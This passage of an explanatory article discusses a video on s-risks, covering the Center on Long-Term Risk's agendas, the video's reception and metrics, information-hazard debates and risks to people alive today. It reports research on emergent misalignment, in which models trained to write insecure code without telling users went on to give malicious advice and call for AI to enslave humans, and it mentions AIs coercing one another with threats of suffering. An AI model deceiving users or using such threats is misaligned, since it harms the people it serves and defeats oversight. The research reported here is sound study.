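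The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since moved even further from the subjects Liu chose. Its current *Research* page gives its goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, and lists two main agendas. One concerns "safe Pareto improvements", which CLR defines as changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, designers could make an AI care about some harmless event as much as it cares about suffering. A rival would then threaten to cause the harmless event, and nobody would suffer if talks broke down. AI systems might never adopt such methods, or might first make commitments that rule them out. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers have begun testing whether current models are willing to make such commitments, but a shortage of staff is slowing the work.

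The other agenda is about the personalities that language models pick up in training. In its annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) describes its part in research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave maliciously much more widely. In the original experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then produced malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. The center's researchers also led work on a partial remedy. Instructing a model to show the bad trait during training, then removing the instruction before use, makes the trait appear much less.

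These experiments came after the video, so Liu couldn't have included them. But they give a new form to his proposal to keep malevolent people away from power. In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed its research on personalities to malevolent ones, and it names spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness among the traits it hopes to keep out of AI systems.

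## How was the video received, and should s-risks be explained to a wide public?

Readers who already knew about s-risks liked the video and had little to say about it. Other people's reactions are mostly unknown. In April 2026, the script had 104 points and nine comments on the EA Forum, including an automatic summary. By August, it had 54 points and two comments on LessWrong, according to the site's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an index of posts on the subject. Points are upvotes minus downvotes, and votes from established members count for more.

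Those are good scores for the channel. The 18 videos that Writer announced on LessWrong between September 2023 and July 2025 have a median score of 33, and only four scored higher than the s-risk video. The highest score is 144, for "That Alien Message".

On the EA Forum, most of the comments under Liu and Writer's post were arguments about factory farming and whether extinction would be preferable. Nobody objected to the video being made. The LessWrong copy has two short comments. One quotes Woody Allen's joke that mankind must choose between despair and total extinction. The other commenter is "fine with exposing future me to s-risk" and asks people not to pulp their brain, so at least one reader would risk a terrible future to avoid certain non-existence.

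Forum regulars don't represent the public, so YouTube views would be a better measure. Liu and Writer didn't publish a view count with the script, and channel trackers give only totals for the whole channel. vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* shows 351,000 subscribers and 22.9 million views in April 2025. By August 2026, OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* showed 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views. OutlierKit also gives an average of about 290,000 views per upload, but that is a poor guide to any one video because a single animation of Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, accounts for about a sixth of the channel's views.

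Other channels have published more data. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* gives the views, watch hours and new subscribers for two videos from AI in Context, a channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The first had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million watch hours, or about nine and a half minutes per view. Messinger and Floyd (2026) report in *New Video* that it has since passed 10 million views. Similar figures for the s-risk video would at least show whether people kept watching once the subject turned grim.

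### Earlier introductions

Max Daniel tried this before Liu and Writer, in a 2017 talk called "Why s-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them", which opened with *Black Mirror*, a television series of dark stories about technology. A LessWrong reader complained of having to scroll a very long way to find out what an s-risk was, and of having lost interest by then, "mainly because generalizing from fiction is not useful". Someone pointed out in reply that the first sentence below the title slide explained the term, but a definition soon appeared at the top of the post.

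Liu's script does better on both counts. It explains the term in its first few sentences and mentions a novel only to respond to the objection that s-risks sound like science fiction.

The talk prompted more debate than the video, though. It has only 31 points on LessWrong but 106 comments, while the video has two comments. One reader called the material the most important thing they had read on the site in a long time, and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks from now on. Another didn't accept that an s-risk could be a million times worse than extinction. By 2024 forum readers were familiar with these arguments, which probably explains much of why the video drew so few comments.

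BBC Future, the BBC's features site, covered s-risks for a general audience in 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk posted its own beginner's guide in 2023, which scored 130 points on the EA Forum, slightly more than the video. The guide is a better introduction for someone willing to read a long article, but a video is worth making because most people aren't.

### A hard goal to care about

In March 2025 Teo Ajantaival, who writes about suffering-focused ethics, posted "Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction" on the EA Forum. He recommends the video as an introduction, alongside Baumann's work and the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide. He also builds on the video's lottery analogy, arguing that people who disagree about buying more tickets can still agree on improving the ones they hold. He sees this as common ground on which people focused on extinction and people focused on s-risks can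 work together.

He also explains why a person might accept all of this and still do nothing. Helping a friend in need is concrete, and you can see when you have finished, whereas preventing s-risks is an abstract, endless task that concerns minds nobody will ever meet. The most anyone can do is shift some probabilities slightly, with a chance of making things worse, and even complete success might have no visible result.

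Ajantaival's remedy is to work towards nearer goals that stand in for the distant one, such as better cooperation in society or safeguards against malevolent leaders. These are easier to measure, and people who have never heard of s-risks can support them. He warns that people can pursue a stand-in too hard, because it is never quite the real goal.

His account of motivation rests on ordinary experience, not on any study of people who work on s-risks, but it fits the video well. Liu tells viewers that prevention is "well worth putting in time and effort" but doesn't give them a particular thing to do. Curing painful diseases and strengthening peace organisations are good proxies in Ajantaival's sense, but a viewer can't do much about either in an evening. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide made a similar complaint, asking for reading lists and concrete opportunities to get involved.

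### What is a minute of watching worth?

The closest thing to a measurement of the channel's value is a 2025 study of YouTube channels about AI safety. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen try to do for these channels what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for health charities, which is to compare how much good each dollar buys. Their unit is the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute":

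views × video length × share watched × *Q*<sub>a</sub> × *Q*<sub>f</sub> × *Q*<sub>m</sub>

Dividing the result by the channel's costs gives a score per dollar. The first three terms measure how long people watched. Where creators didn't supply data, the study assumes that the average viewer watches a third of a video.

*Q*<sub>a</sub> is the quality of the audience, where a random person in the world counts as 1 and influential viewers count for more. *Q*<sub>f</sub> is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. *Q*<sub>m</sub> is how much the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1.

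Suppose a ten-minute video costs $100,000 and gets 300,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average. That makes a million viewer-minutes, or 10 per dollar. Multiplying by an audience factor of 4, which Rational Animations received, and an invented fidelity factor of 0.5 gives a score of 20 for someone who fully agrees with the message. The score is 10 for someone who half agrees, and −10 for someone who thinks the message does moderate harm. People who disagree about publicising s-risks could therefore use this formula correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same video.

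Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the ranking but came eighth because it had spent so much. It was also eighth without the quality factors. Abramovitch and Chen first estimated its costs from known grants, and the channel then gave them a higher total of $4,395,132. Abramovitch remarked that this was more than all the other channels combined had spent. Michael Dickens, a commenter who recalculated the results for ten channels using views instead of minutes, put it ninth, at about five views per dollar.

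Dickens also objected that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first, so counting minutes favours long videos. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. Another commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

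The quality factors also depend heavily on who assigns them. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience three times as highly as that of Rational Animations, largely because he had asked about fifty people to name AI safety YouTubers and all of them thought of Miles first. He met most of them at social venues in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, whose own channels did badly, replied that people thought of Miles because he was the first to make such videos and shows his face in them. When Trazzi re-rated his own YouTube channel, its overall quality factor rose from 0.2 to 2.7.

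Trazzi had an interest in the outcome, but his main criticism is a good one. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* argues that if a video aims to make people act, evaluators should count actions. A video by the small channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI, and about 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of about 2.5%. *RA x ControlAI video*, which Rational Animations made with the campaign group ControlAI, had 1.4 million views. Trazzi believes, from conversations with both organisations, that it produced many fewer emails. If it produced fewer than 2,000, its rate was below 0.15%.

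Trazzi admits that counting emails is short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. The s-risk video asks for no immediate action, so it would score close to zero on his measure even if it had persuaded a future researcher.

None of this shows what the s-risk video achieved. The study averages over everything the channel has made and rates it as a source of AI safety videos. A better test would be to ask viewers what they think before and after watching. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, commenting on the study, said his group had done this with news articles and some YouTube videos about AI. On average, 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and the change lasted. The same method would work for s-risks at little cost.

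### Could publicity make things worse?

A bigger audience is only a good thing if explaining s-risks does no harm. The usual worry is that publicly describing how someone could threaten to cause enormous suffering to get their way might give a person or a future AI the idea. Facts that can do damage by spreading are called information hazards, and some people suspect that parts of this subject qualify.

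In *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, Kat Woods (2025) argues for discussing s-risks openly. She says people have threatened one another with eternal torment for thousands of years, and any advanced AI will have read about it. She compares the fear of giving an artificial superintelligence (ASI) ideas to a snail worrying that it will teach humans about slime. Woods also thinks threats against simulated beings would leave most people unmoved, and that anyone willing to make them has easier and more effective threats available. She doubts that a small, closed group can solve a problem this complex, and would rather have many capable people trying different approaches.

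Woods's second argument is much stronger than her first. A president may well laugh at a threat to simulated beings, but the researchers mainly fear one AI threatening another that does care about such beings, and her first argument doesn't address that case. Her second does, because it is hard to imagine an AI that could carry out such a threat but couldn't think of it. The idea could still be new to less imaginative people, but they can't yet act on it.

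The one commenter who disagreed with Woods granted that her arguments had merit, but thought it unclear whether more openness would help and recommended about the current level of caution. The commenter was more troubled by how she had acted. When many people can each publish something alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten people know of a dangerous idea, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

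The commenter therefore advised Woods to consult worried people in private first, and to withdraw the post if she hadn't, since publishing later is much easier than retracting. Public debate may also be biased towards openness, because the people with the most serious worries are the least willing to spell them out. Woods answered that she had already spoken privately to a number of people and heard nothing that changed her mind, and the discussion ended there. Her post had two points in April 2026, which could mean that voters disliked it or that hardly anyone read it.

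The curse is a good reason to be careful with new and specific ideas, but a weak reason to object to the video, which mentions coercion in only half a sentence and describes nothing that hadn't already been published. Saying nothing about such risks can also be a fault. A critic on the EA Forum complained that Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel, had raised the idea of seeding other planets with wild animals without mentioning how much those animals might suffer.

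Liu has since written a script on this problem. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, a February 2025 video by Liu and Writer, covers the dangers of both harmful knowledge and too much secrecy.

### Risks to people alive now

Also in February 2025, LessWrong user MattAlexander proposed on the site that people should talk more about severe suffering that AI might inflict on humans alive today. Most people care more about themselves and those they know than about distant future beings, so this could win over people who reject longtermism. He lists several ways such suffering might happen, including a sadistic dictator with an obedient AI. But he expects that an AI with the wrong goals would be much more likely to kill people than to keep them alive and suffering.

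He cites an informal guess by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of a near miss in which an AI pursues the opposite of human values at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten.

One commenter thought the approach excellent and said that people don't need to imagine astronomical numbers to be moved. The commenter would put more weight on cruel rulers, because everyone knows that kings have tortured their enemies. MattAlexander replied that a ruler could misuse an AI in this way only if someone had first worked out how to make it obey, which may not happen.

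MattAlexander's proposal would probably hold viewers' attention better than galaxies of factory farms. But even the torture of everyone now alive would involve only about eight billion people, and it might not be an s-risk unless it went on for an extremely long time. Extinction from AI would also threaten people alive today, and campaigners can already warn them about that. A video made on his plan would have to persuade viewers, on much weaker evidence, that something worse than death could happen to them personally, and it would frighten some of them badly.
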